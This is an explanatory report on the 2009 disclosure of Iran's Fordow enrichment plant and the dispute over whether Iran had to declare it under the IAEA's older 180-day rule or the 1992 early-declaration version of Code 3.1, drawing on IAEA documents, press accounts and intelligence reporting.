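# Fordow's exposure in 2009 and the dispute over when Iran had to declare new nuclear facilities

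## Nuclear safeguards and the two versions of the declaration rule

Iran built the Fordow uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain about 20 kilometers north of the city of Qom. It first disclosed the plant on 21 September 2009 to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert their declared nuclear material to weapons. Four days later, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France revealed the plant at a press conference, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*.

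Iran said it had reported the plant earlier than the rules required. The Agency disagreed. In the *Introductory Statement by IAEA Director General Mohamed Elbaradei to the IAEA Board* of November 2009, ElBaradei said Iran should have reported the plant as soon as it decided to build it. By the time of his statement, construction was well advanced, and Iran planned to start operations in 2011.

Both positions rest on Code 3.1, a clause that exists in two versions. Under the older version, a state must normally declare a new plant at least 180 days before nuclear material first enters it. Under the newer one, the state must declare the plant as soon as it decides to build it. Because an enrichment plant takes years to build, Iran's declaration could be months early under the older version but years late under the newer one.

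### What a safeguards agreement covers

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, requires every member except the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to go without nuclear weapons and accept international checks. Each of these countries signs its own agreement with the IAEA. Iran's Safeguards Agreement entered into force on 15 May 1974, and its wording follows a model that IAEA member states negotiated in 1970 and 1971.

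The first article of the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974) requires Iran to let the Agency check any "source or special fissionable material" that Iran uses for peaceful purposes, which in practice means uranium, plutonium and thorium. Under Article 28, the aim is to detect in good time any diversion of significant quantities to weapons or unknown purposes, and to deter diversion by making early detection likely. The Agency relies mainly on accounts that Iran keeps of its nuclear material, which inspectors compare with their own measurements. Seals and cameras help to cover the time between visits.

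The system is therefore based on nuclear material rather than buildings. The full procedures apply only once uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel. Some clearly nuclear installations fall outside the agreement. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) explains that Iran had no duty to declare a workshop that made centrifuge parts or a plant that produced heavy water.

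Iran has to declare an enrichment plant because it will hold nuclear material, but the difficulty is deciding when. During most of the plant's construction, there is no nuclear material inside for an inspector to weigh or count. Until the state declares the plant, the IAEA has little chance of getting in. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*, a briefing for members of the US Congress, notes that safeguards agreements in practice let the IAEA inspect and monitor only what the government has declared.

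### Why an enrichment plant can make fuel or weapons material

Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Almost all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. In a gas centrifuge, a cylinder spins uranium hexafluoride gas at high speed. The heavier molecules move toward the wall, leaving the gas nearer the center slightly richer in uranium-235. Because one centrifuge does so little enrichment, operators connect many of them into cascades, in which each stage passes its enriched gas to the next.

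Power reactors use uranium enriched to about 5% at most, and weapons need about 90%. The same kind of centrifuge can produce both. To reach the higher level, an operator can put enriched gas through further stages or feed it back in.

This is why a centrifuge plant attracts suspicion that a power station does not. Iran said its enrichment program was meant to fuel its reactors, and in 2003 it planned to install more than 50,000 centrifuges at Natanz, its larger plant. The Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, calculated that so many machines could also produce enough material for at least 25 nuclear weapons a year. An inspector cannot tell what a plant is for from the machines alone, and also needs to know its size and layout and what goes in and comes out, preferably before it starts operating.

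### How the rules fit together

The Safeguards Agreement is a treaty that mostly states principles. Article 39 leaves the working details to a second document, the Subsidiary Arrangements, which Iran and the Agency negotiate and can change by agreement without amending the treaty. James Acton (2009) notes in *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility* that the parties usually make such changes by exchanging letters. Code 3.1 is a clause of the Subsidiary Arrangements.

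Article 42 of the treaty says that the Subsidiary Arrangements shall set the time limits for giving the Agency design information on new facilities. It also requires Iran to provide the information "as early as possible before nuclear material is introduced into a new facility", and Code 3.1 turns that phrase into a specific deadline. The IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009), given to the Agency's governing body six months before the Fordow announcement, identifies Article 42, together with the general duty in Article 8 to supply information, as the operative treaty obligation.

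Under Article 43, design information describes a facility's purpose, capacity and location, the general layout of the important equipment, the path nuclear material will take through the building, and the operator's system for tracking that material. States submit it on a form called a Design Information Questionnaire. The Agency may ask only for the minimum it needs, and a state can keep especially sensitive drawings on its own premises for inspectors to read there.

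Inspectors use the description to plan their work. They divide the plant into zones so they can compare what enters each zone with what leaves it. They also choose where to measure the flow and where to put cameras and seals. Under Article 48, they can visit the site to check that the building matches the description, a process the Agency calls design information verification. Iran sent a preliminary questionnaire for Fordow with a letter of 18 October 2009, and inspectors made their first verification visit on 26 and 27 October, as the IAEA (2009) reported the following month.

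From 1976, Iran's Subsidiary Arrangements contained the 180-day rule, which was then the Agency's standard text. It normally required a state to send design information at least 180 days before the plant was due to receive its first nuclear material.

### Why the Agency changed the rule in 1992

The 180-day rule had a gap because the deadline depended on a date that the state itself chose, the day on which it would bring in nuclear material. A government could finish an entire plant without telling anyone and still comply with its agreement, as long as that day was far enough away. The best account of this gap is *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history that two US national laboratories produced from the records of the Board of Governors, the Agency's 35-country governing body.

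Notice of 180 days had once seemed long enough for inspectors to check a design and work out how to safeguard the plant. In practice, states gave between 30 and 180 days' notice. By then, construction was often too far along for inspectors to check details that are easy to see only while a plant is being built.

The paper that the Board eventually approved, which Rosenthal and colleagues reprint, first gives a political reason for early notice: telling the Agency at the time of the decision to build would create confidence in the plant's peaceful purpose. It then lists the practical benefits of more time. Designers could include features that make a plant easier to inspect, which costs least while the plant is still being designed. If a new type of plant needed new inspection methods, the Agency could develop them and budget for the work. It could also agree a schedule with the state and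 the operator for installing its equipment during construction and checking the design as the plant was built.

Much of this was a planning problem that the Agency might have tolerated for longer, but discoveries in Iraq made it urgent. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with special powers from the UN Security Council found that Iraq had been running a large secret nuclear weapons program while under safeguards. Some of the work was done in buildings inspectors had never visited at Al Tuwaitha, a research center where the IAEA was already inspecting three declared facilities. Larger plants were at undeclared sites around the country.

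These plants fell into two legal groups. Some, such as the uranium conversion plant at Al Jesira and an enrichment plant at Al Tarmiya, were already working with nuclear material, and Iraq had broken its agreement by hiding them. Others, including a second enrichment plant of the same type at Ash Sharqat and a centrifuge plant at Al Furat, were well into construction but had not received nuclear material. Rosenthal and colleagues note that Iraq had no firm duty to tell the Agency about this second group until 180 days before the material arrived.

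An earlier deadline would probably not have stopped Iraq from hiding its facilities, since a government that conceals a working plant can also conceal a building site. But the change could remove an excuse. Under the 180-day rule, a state caught with a half-built enrichment plant can say it was going to declare the plant later, and nobody can show otherwise. That answer no longer works if the duty to declare begins with the decision to build. One aim of the proposal by the IAEA Secretariat, the Agency's permanent staff, was therefore to remove any ambiguity about whether a state intended to put a new facility under safeguards. The other two were to make it harder for a state to bring a plant into operation unnoticed and to help inspectors prepare.

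The Secretariat put the proposal to the Board in November 1991. Britain, France, Russia and the United States supported it. Most of the doubts came from countries that would have to do the reporting. Germany, with support from Canada, Cuba and Egypt, said it would be hard to tell which information was relevant at the start of a project. Bulgaria pointed out that foreign firms sometimes design a country's plants, and that the country would need their consent before passing anything on. India and Zaire thought that information from the earliest stages was too trivial to be worth the cost of collecting. India and Pakistan, neither of which had the kind of agreement the change concerned, preferred better enforcement of the existing rules to new ones.

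Brazil, speaking also for Argentina, suggested asking for the information in stages, and the final text adopts this approach. This partly meets the German objection, because the first report can be short.

| Point in the project | 180-day rule | Early-declaration rule, as the Board approved it in 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to build, or to authorize building | Nothing due | Preliminary design information: what the plant is, its purpose, capacity and location |
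| Design work | Nothing due | More detail as the design develops |
| At least 180 days before construction starts | Nothing due | Completed questionnaire based on construction plans |
| At least 180 days before nuclear material first arrives | Completed questionnaire | Second questionnaire, describing the plant as built |

The old deadline survived as the last step of the new rule. What changed was everything before it.

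The Board approved the text in February 1992. The official record, the IAEA Director General's September 1992 report to member states, *Strengthening of the Safeguards System*, says that the Board "endorsed" the Secretariat's recommendations and that adopting them required changes to the Subsidiary Arrangements. The Board had called on states to supply the information early and asked them to adapt their arrangements where necessary, but it had not changed the arrangements itself. The Agency therefore had to take the new wording, which many documents call the modified Code 3.1, to each country in turn.

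### Iran's letters of 2003 and 2007

Iran kept the 180-day rule for another eleven years, and under that rule it began building two enrichment plants at Natanz, a pilot plant and a much larger commercial one. Their existence became public in August 2002. Iran first declared both plants during ElBaradei's visit to them on 21 and 22 February 2003. By then it had installed more than 100 of about 1,000 planned centrifuges in the pilot plant.

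The Arms Control Association wrote at the time that building the plants without telling the Agency did not in itself violate Iran's agreement as it then stood. Secretly testing centrifuges with uranium would have violated it, but Iran denied doing so. Even the 180-day deadline seems to have been applied loosely. Iran said that the pilot plant would start up in June 2003, only about four months after the visit, yet the IAEA's report that month did not list Natanz among Iran's reporting failures. The failures it listed concerned uranium that Iran had imported in 1991 and later processed, the places where it had processed the uranium, and out-of-date information on older facilities.

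During ElBaradei's visit, Iran also said that it would accept the modified Code 3.1, and it confirmed this in a letter dated 26 February 2003. From then on, according to the IAEA, Iran's Subsidiary Arrangements required it to provide preliminary design information on a new facility as soon as it had decided to build. As the IAEA Legal Adviser later explained the rule, the duty begins when the state decides to build the facility or to authorize the work, "whichever is earlier". A state where one body authorizes a project and another carries it out therefore cannot wait for the second decision before providing the information.

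Iran followed the new rule on 5 May 2003, when it told the Agency that it intended to build a heavy water research reactor at Arak, with construction planned to start in 2004. Under the 180-day rule, Iran could have withheld these plans for years.

The second letter came four years later. On 24 March 2007 the UN Security Council adopted resolution 1747, which added to the sanctions on Iran over its enrichment program. The next day a government spokesman announced on state television that the cabinet had decided to suspend the code in response, World Nuclear News reported in *Iran defiant as UN imposes further sanctions*. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and Relevant Provisions of Security Council* (2007), Iran told the Agency in a letter dated 29 March that it had "suspended" the modified Code 3.1, which it described as "accepted in 2003, but not yet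 ratified by the parliament", and would "revert" to the 1976 version. On 30 March the Agency asked Iran to reconsider.

Iran did not. When it reported Fordow two and a half years later, it still regarded itself as back under the 180-day rule, while the Agency held that the early-declaration rule still applied.

### The Additional Protocol is a separate agreement

The early-declaration rule is separate from the Additional Protocol, though people often take it to be part of that agreement. Both came from the reforms that followed the discoveries in Iraq. The Board changed Code 3.1 in 1992 under powers the Agency already had. The Additional Protocol needed new legal authority, so member states had to negotiate it, and the Board did not approve the model text until May 1997. A country that adopts it concludes a new agreement in addition to its existing one.

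Code 3.1 sets the date by which a state must describe a new nuclear facility, while the Additional Protocol gives inspectors information about, and access to, places that the older agreements hardly cover, such as uranium mines, certain research projects and factories that make centrifuge components. The difference came up in early 2003, when the Agency asked to visit and take samples at the Kalaye Electric Company's workshop in Tehran, where Iran had made centrifuge parts. Iran at first refused, saying that such visits were compulsory only for a country with an Additional Protocol in force, but it later let inspectors in. Code 3.1 did not apply because the workshop was not a nuclear facility.

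Iran accepted the modified Code 3.1 in February 2003, some months before it accepted the Additional Protocol. Acton suspects that the confusion arose because Iran accepted both measures at the same time, but in June ElBaradei was still encouraging Iran to conclude an Additional Protocol. Iran signed one on 18 December 2003, applied it voluntarily until February 2006, and began applying it again in January 2016, according to the IAEA (2025). Iran had therefore stopped applying the Additional Protocol more than a year before it sent the letter about Code 3.1.

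The Board has also treated the modified Code 3.1 and the Additional Protocol separately. In its November 2009 resolution on Fordow, the IAEA Board (2009) urged Iran to apply the modified code and, separately, to ratify and implement the protocol. A country can owe the Agency early notice of a new plant without having an Additional Protocol. Acton wrote in 2009 that every non-nuclear-weapon state with significant nuclear activities had by then agreed to the modified code, including those that had never accepted the protocol.

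## How the Fordow plant was found and made public

The United States and its allies had been searching for a second Iranian enrichment plant for several years when their intelligence services came across the mountain at Fordow. A senior official explained why in the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), the transcript of a session with reporters on the day of the announcement. Inspectors visited Natanz regularly and would notice if Iran began making weapons-grade uranium there. If Iran expelled them, other governments would assume it was doing so. Iran would therefore do better to build another plant in secret if it wanted the option of a bomb.

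At least one lead became public in December 2005, when the National Council of Resistance of Iran, the exile group whose information had helped to expose Natanz, announced that tunnels were being dug at Qom for an underground nuclear facility. The Sunday Times recalled the claim in September 2009, in an article included in the US Air Force Counterproliferation Center's digest of press reports, the *CPC Outreach Journal* (2009). The newspaper listed Iranian dissidents among the sources that helped to identify the site. The officials at the White House briefing would not discuss sources.

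### What the intelligence services knew, and when

The official record of the discovery is short, consisting mainly of the White House transcript of unnamed officials, some written talking points and answers, a State Department cable, and an interview that CIA director Leon Panetta gave the following month. Almost everything else comes from officials who spoke to newspapers anonymously. Helene Cooper and Mark Mazzetti of the New York Times wrote that all their sources wanted the story known because it would help the case against Iran.

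TIME's *CIA Knew About Iran's Secret Nuclear Plant Long Before Disclosure* (2009), the article based on the Panetta interview, gives the earliest date, 2006. That year, it reports, the CIA noticed that Iran had moved an anti-aircraft battery to the mountain. This suggested that Iran was building something important there but did not show what it was. An unnamed US counterterrorism official said that analysts had considered several explanations. Roland Jacquard, a security consultant in Paris, said that some had warned it might be a decoy to hold Western attention while Iran worked elsewhere.

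Panetta said on the record that he heard about the site in January 2009, during the presidential transition, and then spent months trying to get better intelligence on it, partly through covert operations. The story of the battery concerns an earlier period, and TIME does not attribute it to him.

US intelligence officials gave the Washington Post a slightly later date, saying they had learned of the facility by early 2007. The difference may mean little, because officials could have noticed a guarded tunnel before they suspected an enrichment plant.

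In November 2007, US intelligence agencies judged that Iran's covert enrichment work had probably stopped in 2003 and had probably not restarted by the middle of 2007. The journalist Gareth Porter (Common Dreams, 2009) cited an intelligence source who had seen the full, unpublished estimate and said it contained no evidence of a second enrichment site, even though US intelligence was already watching the tunnels near Qom. The New York Times reported that the classified text listed more than a dozen suspect locations, but officials would not say whether Fordow was one of them. Both reports could be correct if the agencies knew about the tunnels in 2007 but had no firm view of their purpose.

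Britain may have supplied the intelligence that changed Western agencies' view of Fordow. The fullest account is a New York Times investigation, which also ran in The Irish Times as *Executed British mole was key to eliminating any doubts that Iran pursued nuclear weapons* (2023). According to its sources, Western agencies had long known from satellite images that Iran was building something deep inside the mountain, but they took it for a military storage site. In April 2008 a senior British intelligence official flew to Tel Aviv and told Israeli counterparts that Britain had a spy with access to Iran's nuclear and defense secrets. Three Western officials said Britain shared intelligence on Fordow with Israeli and other friendly services that year. The New York Times identified the spy as Alireza Akbari, a former Iranian deputy defense minister, whom Iran executed in January 2023.

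Most of the people behind this account asked not to be named, but Yoni Koren, chief of staff to Israel's defense minister in 2008, said openly that the information about Fordow "shocked us". Britain has never acknowledged Akbari as its agent. Iranian state television broadcast videos in which Akbari described being recruited, but he said in an audio message that the confessions were coerced, and his family denies that he was a spy. The claim that a British source provided important information in 2008 is therefore safer than the claim that the source was Akbari.

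The US government reached a firm conclusion in early 2009. In its *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility*, a set of answers prepared for the announcement, the government wrote that evidence had accumulated "earlier this year" and given it "high confidence" that the site was meant for enrichment. Iran was then installing the infrastructure that centrifuges need. Unnamed officials told the New York Times that their breakthrough came that spring, when they saw equipment going into the tunnels.

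The anonymous officials told the newspaper that the plant would hold P-1 centrifuges, an old Pakistani design. But the US State Department's *Existence of a Covert Uranium Enrichment Facility in Iran* (2009), a cable to all US embassies, instructed diplomats to say that the United States did not know which type Iran would use.

One answer at the White House briefing is harder to reconcile with this history. A reporter asked when the government had decided that the tunnels were for centrifuges, and what had persuaded it. The official replied that the government had information "from the very beginning" that Iran intended to build a covert centrifuge plant, and that it had waited for construction to catch up with that intent. According to the written answers prepared for the same announcement, the government had high confidence only in 2009.

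The two statements can both be true, because an agency may hold an early report for years before trusting it. In that case, "the very beginning" is unlikely to mean 2006, when analysts still thought the site might be a decoy. It fits better with 2008, when the British information reportedly displaced the theory that the site was for storage. The written answers are probably the better guide to what the government could have proved and when, since they agree with the cable and with what the counterterrorism official told TIME.

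### Why the three governments waited

When a reporter asked why the U.S. government had not exposed the plant years earlier, an official at the White House briefing said that doing so would have been "a terrible mistake". Early in construction, a facility of this kind could have had many uses, so the government wanted to wait until the site was undeniably a centrifuge plant.

This argument is reasonable. If the three governments had accused Iran in 2007, when the tunnel had no centrifuge piping to show its purpose, Iran could have shown inspectors an empty chamber and called it a shelter. It could then have left the site unused and built the plant somewhere else, and the accusers would have lost their credibility and their ability to monitor the project.

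The credibility of US intelligence was already weak because the United States had gone to war in Iraq in 2003 over weapons that did not exist. Obama said he had held back the intelligence on Fordow for months because it was important to be sure it was right, which the New York Times took as a reference to Iraq. Chinese officials were still wary when they heard the evidence in September 2009. A US official told the newspaper that they did not want "to buy a pig in a poke".

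Besides doubt about the site, the United States had a diplomatic reason to delay disclosing it. By the spring of 2009 it was confident of what it had found, but it still waited until late September. Obama had offered Iran direct talks and, during a policy review in April, told aides that the facts about the site should come out early in any negotiation. In late July he asked US intelligence officials to prepare a detailed presentation with their British and French counterparts by the third week of September, when world leaders would gather at the UN General Assembly.

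Officials described several ways they might have used the presentation. If Iran came to the talks, the United States would show the Iranians the evidence directly. If Iran stayed away, according to TIME, Obama would reveal the plant in a speech to the General Assembly. The presentation would also be ready if the story leaked or Iran disclosed the site itself. TIME also reported that European governments had pushed for immediate exposure.

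While the three governments waited, construction continued, and a nearly finished plant is harder to stop than a half-dug one. The Agency also lost the chance to observe the plant being built, one of the benefits early declaration was supposed to bring. Iran caused that loss, but the governments prolonged it by keeping what they knew from the inspectors.

ElBaradei, then in his last months as the Agency's Director General, resented this. In his memoir *The Age of Deception* (2011), he recalls that Obama called him on 12 September 2009 to discuss Iran and a proposal to supply fuel for its research reactor. Ten days later he learned from Robert Einhorn, a US official, that the Americans had known about the Fordow site for two years. Einhorn said they had not been sure what it was, which ElBaradei thought "sounded like a bogus excuse". He suspected they had hoped to catch Iran with the plant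 running.

Little evidence supports his suspicion. US officials did not expect enrichment at Fordow before 2010, and by the summer of 2009 they were planning to disclose the site within months. His complaint that the Agency was excluded is better supported, at least for the period after the spring, when the Americans no longer had serious doubts.

The delay also allowed Iran to write to the Agency before the announcement. On the day of the announcement, a senior Iranian official told Reuters that if the plant were covert, Iran would not have informed the Agency about it. White House officials dismissed the letter as a cursory admission that came years after construction had begun.

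### The week of 21 September 2009

Iran's letter reached ElBaradei on Monday 21 September at Vienna airport, as he was leaving for a UN Security Council summit in New York. According to the IAEA, Iran wrote that it had "decided to construct a new pilot fuel enrichment plant" that would enrich uranium to no more than 5%. Iran referred to its right to protect sensitive nuclear facilities through "passive defense", meaning measures such as dispersal and burial that help a site survive an attack. It added that the necessary infrastructure was in place, that construction was under way, and that further information would follow "in an appropriate and due time".

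The letter apparently did not identify the site. US officials wrote in their talking points that they assumed the letter referred to the plant they had been tracking.

ElBaradei remembers showing the letter to Einhorn and two other US officials at the Waldorf Astoria on the day he arrived. The New York Times and the Washington Post reported that the Americans learned of it on Tuesday. By either account, the Agency told them within about a day of receiving the letter.

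On 22 September Iran wrote to the Agency again, this time with preliminary design information for a nuclear power plant it planned to build at Darkhovin. The Agency had been asking for this since December 2007. In both letters Iran presented the information as a sign of its wish to cooperate, not as something it owed the Agency.

That night five of Obama's closest security advisers met at the Waldorf and argued into the early hours about how to respond. Cooper and Mazzetti reported in the New York Times that Iran's letter had surprised the Americans, who were angry at how much it left out. The Americans were also pleased, because the letter gave them a reason to publish their evidence and use it to seek support for sanctions.

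Obama met his advisers on the morning of Wednesday 23 September and decided to tell the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, about the plant in person that afternoon. Russia and China could both veto sanctions in the Security Council. According to the White House, Medvedev received only a "heads-up", and the technical evidence came later. Obama had already met the Chinese president, Hu Jintao, without mentioning the plant, so a White House adviser informed Chinese officials separately.

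After meeting Obama, Medvedev told reporters that sanctions rarely work but are sometimes inevitable. *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed*, Crail's article for Arms Control Today, noted that Russia had previously seen little use in more sanctions. The news about Fordow may not have been the only reason Russia's position changed. The Sunday Times reported that many people saw the change as a concession in return for Obama's recent decision to cancel a missile defense system in eastern Europe.

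On Thursday 24 September Obama chaired the Security Council. European officials wanted him to accuse Iran in front of the other leaders there. White House officials replied that they had not yet briefed their allies or the Agency, and that the accusation would draw attention away from the resolution on nuclear weapons Obama wanted the Council to adopt. During the meeting Obama's national security adviser, James Jones, led his Russian counterpart out of the chamber to tell him that the United States would publish the intelligence.

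That afternoon in Vienna, US, British and French intelligence officials briefed the Agency. They described the plant, the sites making materials and equipment for it, and how Iran had come to build it. The White House official said inspectors needed this wider picture because they try to understand how a facility fits into a country's whole program. Panetta and ElBaradei both say Israel also took part in the work, although the public statements mention only the other three countries. The US government's *Public Points for Qom Disclosure* dates the briefing to Wednesday, probably by mistake, since the cable, the White House officials and Obama all put it on Thursday.

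The leaders of the United States, France and Britain announced the plant's existence at 8:43 a.m. on Friday 25 September 2009 in Pittsburgh, where they had gathered for a G20 summit. Obama (2009), in *Remarks With President Nicolas Sarkozy of France and Prime Minister Gordon Brown*, said that Iran had been building a covert enrichment plant near Qom for several years and had written to the Agency only long after construction began. He said that the plant's size and configuration did not fit a peaceful program, and he asked the Agency to investigate and report to its Board. Sarkozy threatened sanctions if Iran did not change course by December. Brown spoke of "the serial deception of many years". German chancellor Angela Merkel could not be there but endorsed Obama's remarks.

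The Agency acknowledged Iran's letter the same day. It also asked how far construction had gone, when Iran planned to bring in nuclear material, and how soon inspectors could visit. It requested a detailed Design Information Questionnaire.

### Whether Iran knew that others had found the plant

US officials said Iran sent the letter because it had learned that others knew about the site. One official at the White House briefing said Iran had learned this "fairly recently". The Americans knew before 21 September that Iran had found out, and they expected that it might disclose the plant to protect itself. The officials refused to say how Iran had found out or whether there had been a leak.

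The United States never published its evidence, and its statements on the subject vary in strength. In the public talking points, the letter "may have been prompted" by Iranian fears of exposure. In the US government's prepared answers, the intelligence agencies wrote "We do not know" in response to the question of why Iran revealed the plant when it did. Porter emphasized this reply, with some justification, since much of the press coverage treated fear of exposure as the established reason.

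The statements do not strictly contradict each other, because a government can know that another has discovered a leak and still be unsure why it acted on a particular day. But the press accounts give different dates. Officials told the New York Times that they became aware of Iran's discovery in late spring, while the Washington Post placed it in early September, around the time Iran agreed to talks. Iran's letter looks like a quick reaction if the later date is right, but if the earlier one is, Iran waited for months and something else must help to explain the timing.

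Iran may have disclosed the plant because it had reason to expect the other side to raise it at the approaching talks on 1 October. In an article published by Common Dreams, Porter argued instead that Iran felt less threatened by a US attack than it had in 2007 and so had less reason to hide the site. There is no direct evidence for either explanation. The most plausible reading is still that Iran was trying to get ahead of an accusation, but this is an inference from how closely the letter preceded the talks and from the word of unnamed officials.

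### The first inspection

Iran agreed to an inspection when ElBaradei visited Tehran on 4 October. US officials had wanted inspectors at the site quickly because they feared that Iran would remove equipment or documents, but the inspection took place on 26 and 27 October, a month after the Pittsburgh announcement.

The inspectors saw every part of the plant, photographed the piping and other equipment, and took environmental samples, which can reveal traces of uranium. The IAEA reported in November that Iran was building the plant to hold sixteen cascades, with about 3,000 centrifuges in all. Construction was at an advanced stage, but there were no centrifuges inside. The centrifuge mounts, main pipes, electrical cabinets, and cold traps, which collect uranium gas, were in place but not yet connected. A building outside held transformers and water chillers.

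Iran said that it had not brought any nuclear material into the plant. It planned to install only IR-1 centrifuges, its version of the P-1, as the anonymous US officials had predicted, but said that it could adapt the plant for more advanced machines. Some of the equipment in the tunnels had come from Natanz.

The plant matched both the design in Iran's questionnaire and the detailed information that several member states had given the Agency. The second match matters more, because Iran completed the questionnaire after the three governments had briefed the Agency and could hardly have described a different building. The intelligence was right about the plant's design, at least, and the comparison with Iraq did not hold on that point.

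On 5 November Reuters ran a story headlined "IAEA Found Nothing Serious At Iran Site", which the blog Fabius Maximus (2009) cited as proof that the plant was insignificant. The Agency's formal report eleven days later was less reassuring. Inspectors could establish what Iran was building by walking through the tunnels, but not when it had decided to build the plant or what it had originally meant to do there. The Agency therefore asked to interview the project manager and the designers and to see the original engineering drawings. It also asked Iran to confirm that it had not decided to build any other nuclear facility without declaring it.

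## Iran's case that it declared the plant early

Acton reported on the day of the Pittsburgh announcement that Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, had called the Fordow plant "perfectly legal". A week later, an unnamed "informed political source" who spoke for the government gave most of Iran's reasons in Iran Watch's *Statement on Fardoo Nuclear Facility* (2009). Ali Asghar Soltanieh, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, expanded on them in speeches and letters that the Agency circulated to its members at Iran's request.

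### Why Iran says nothing was due in 2009

Iran argued that the date it decided to build Fordow was irrelevant because it had returned to the 180-day rule in March 2007. In September 2009 the plant contained no nuclear material, and Iran did not plan to operate it until 2011. By this reasoning, Iran wrote to the Agency long before it had to.

The political source said that a state could install every centrifuge before it had to notify the Agency, openly claiming as a right the gap that the Board had tried to close in 1992. The source said that Iran could lawfully have kept silent but had given notice almost 18 months before uranium would arrive, to build confidence.

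Soltanieh gave the Board the same figure on 27 November 2009. In that speech, which appears in the IAEA's *Comunicación de 3 de diciembre de 2009 recibida de la Misión Permanente* (2010), he added that Iran had submitted its questionnaire, opened the whole site to inspectors and let them take samples and photographs. He later said that the 180-day rule required none of this. His claim was weaker on access, because the IAEA Legal Adviser had told the Board in March 2009, in a dispute over the Arak reactor, that once a state has supplied design information, the Agency may check it at any stage of construction.

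The claim that Fordow held no nuclear material is better supported, because in October inspectors found no centrifuges there to feed uranium into. The political source also said that no machinery or equipment had reached the site. That was almost certainly untrue, since inspectors found much of the equipment in place less than four weeks later.

Natanz is a partial precedent for Iran's case, because the Agency did not count the undeclared construction there among Iran's reporting failures in 2003. The source also said that Iran had declared Natanz much earlier than it had to, but this is wrong for the pilot plant, because Iran gave less than 180 days' notice.

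### The deadline under each rule

Iran wrote in a letter of 28 October 2009 that the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran, the government body that runs the nuclear program, received the Fordow site in the second half of 2007 and then began building the plant. The IAEA quotes the letter in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009). The deadlines below assume that Iran also decided to build the plant in those six months.

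| Rule | Event that sets the deadline | Last day to report | Iran's letter of 21 September 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-declaration rule | Decision on 1 July 2007 | 1 July 2007 | 813 days late |
| Early-declaration rule | Decision on 31 December 2007 | 31 December 2007 | 630 days late |
| 180-day rule | Nuclear material arrives on 1 January 2011 | 5 July 2010 | 287 days early |
| 180-day rule | Nuclear material arrives on 21 March 2011, 18 months after the letter | 22 September 2010 | 366 days early |
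| 180-day rule | Nuclear material arrives on 31 December 2011 | 4 July 2011 | 651 days early |

The delays in the table run from the day of the decision, a strict reading of "as soon as". Allowing Iran a few weeks to write a letter would make little difference to delays of 21 to 27 months.

Different assumptions are also unlikely to change the result under the 180-day rule. The rule requires design information, and the September letter contained almost none, so a strict reader might date the declaration to 28 October, when Iran submitted a revised questionnaire. Iran would still have been 250 days ahead of the earliest deadline in the table. The September letter would have been late only if Iran had planned to bring in uranium before 20 March 2010, which seems unlikely because the plant had no centrifuges in late October.

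Iran once overstated how early it had declared the plant. After the Board voted to criticize Iran on 27 November, Soltanieh said that Iran had declared the plant 18 months ahead of the timetable in its agreement. Eighteen months was the time left before nuclear material would arrive, and by Iran's own figures the letter came about a year before the deadline.

Some Iranian officials say the work began after 2007. Ali Akbar Salehi, head of the Atomic Energy Organization, told reporters that his agency took over a military ammunition dump near Qom in 2008, according to IPS's *New Doubt Cast on U.S. Claim Qom Plant is Illicit*. The political source said construction began about a year before October 2009. Even a decision to build in the autumn of 2008 would make the letter about a year late under the early-declaration rule. The declaration was late under that rule by every date Iran has offered,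 so Iran's case depends on the 180-day rule having applied.

The 2007 date gives Iran a second defense. Even if the early-declaration rule bound Iran until Iran suspended it in March 2007, the rule would not cover a decision made later that year, though it would cover one made in 2006. Joshua Pollack noticed how well the date suited Iran, and wrote in Arms Control Wonk's *Modified Limited Hangout @ Qom, MNSR* (2009) that nobody believed it.

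Iranian officials offered the Agency one piece of physical evidence that they had adapted an existing tunnel. A diplomat told Arms Control Today that Fordow's cascades would each hold about 190 centrifuges, compared with 164 at Natanz, and that the Iranians said they had changed the number to fit the space. They argued that a tunnel designed for enrichment would not have required this change. If so, the tunnel is older than the plant's design, but this does not show when Iran decided to put a plant there.

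### Whether parliament had to approve the 2003 change

In its letter of March 2007, Iran justified returning to the 180-day rule on the grounds that parliament had not yet ratified the change Iran accepted in 2003. This argument assumes that such a change binds Iran only once parliament approves it. The political source added that parliament had ratified the 180-day rule in 1976. If both statements are right, the government could drop a change that had never taken full legal effect, and the older rule would still apply.

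Acton replied that Iran's parliament had ratified the Safeguards Agreement but never the original Subsidiary Arrangements, which no country submits to its legislature. If the lack of a parliamentary vote invalidated the 2003 change, it would also invalidate the 180-day rule. He also pointed out that Iran regularly changed its Subsidiary Arrangements without a vote. As the Natanz plant grew, Iran reluctantly agreed to tighter safeguards there, and each improvement required such a change.

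Acton and the political source contradict each other about 1976, and neither cites a parliamentary record. The source may have confused the Subsidiary Arrangements with the Safeguards Agreement, which parliament did approve. Even if the source is right, Acton's point about the later changes is enough to defeat the argument, because Iran cannot insist on parliamentary approval only for the amendment it wants to leave when it treated approval as optional for routine ones.

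The ratification argument would make more sense for the Additional Protocol, a separate treaty that Iran had signed but not ratified, than for Code 3.1, which is not a separate treaty. Iran maintained, in comments carried by its state news agency, IRNA (2014), that the protocol could not bind a country before ratification, which is a normal position to take on a treaty.

Soltanieh later undercut the argument in a March 2010 speech, reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication datée du 7 avril 2010 reçue de la mission permanente* (2010). He called the early-declaration rule only a recommendation by the Board, which legislatures did not have to ratify. If the rule did not need ratification, the lack of ratification cannot explain why Iran was free to stop following the rule.

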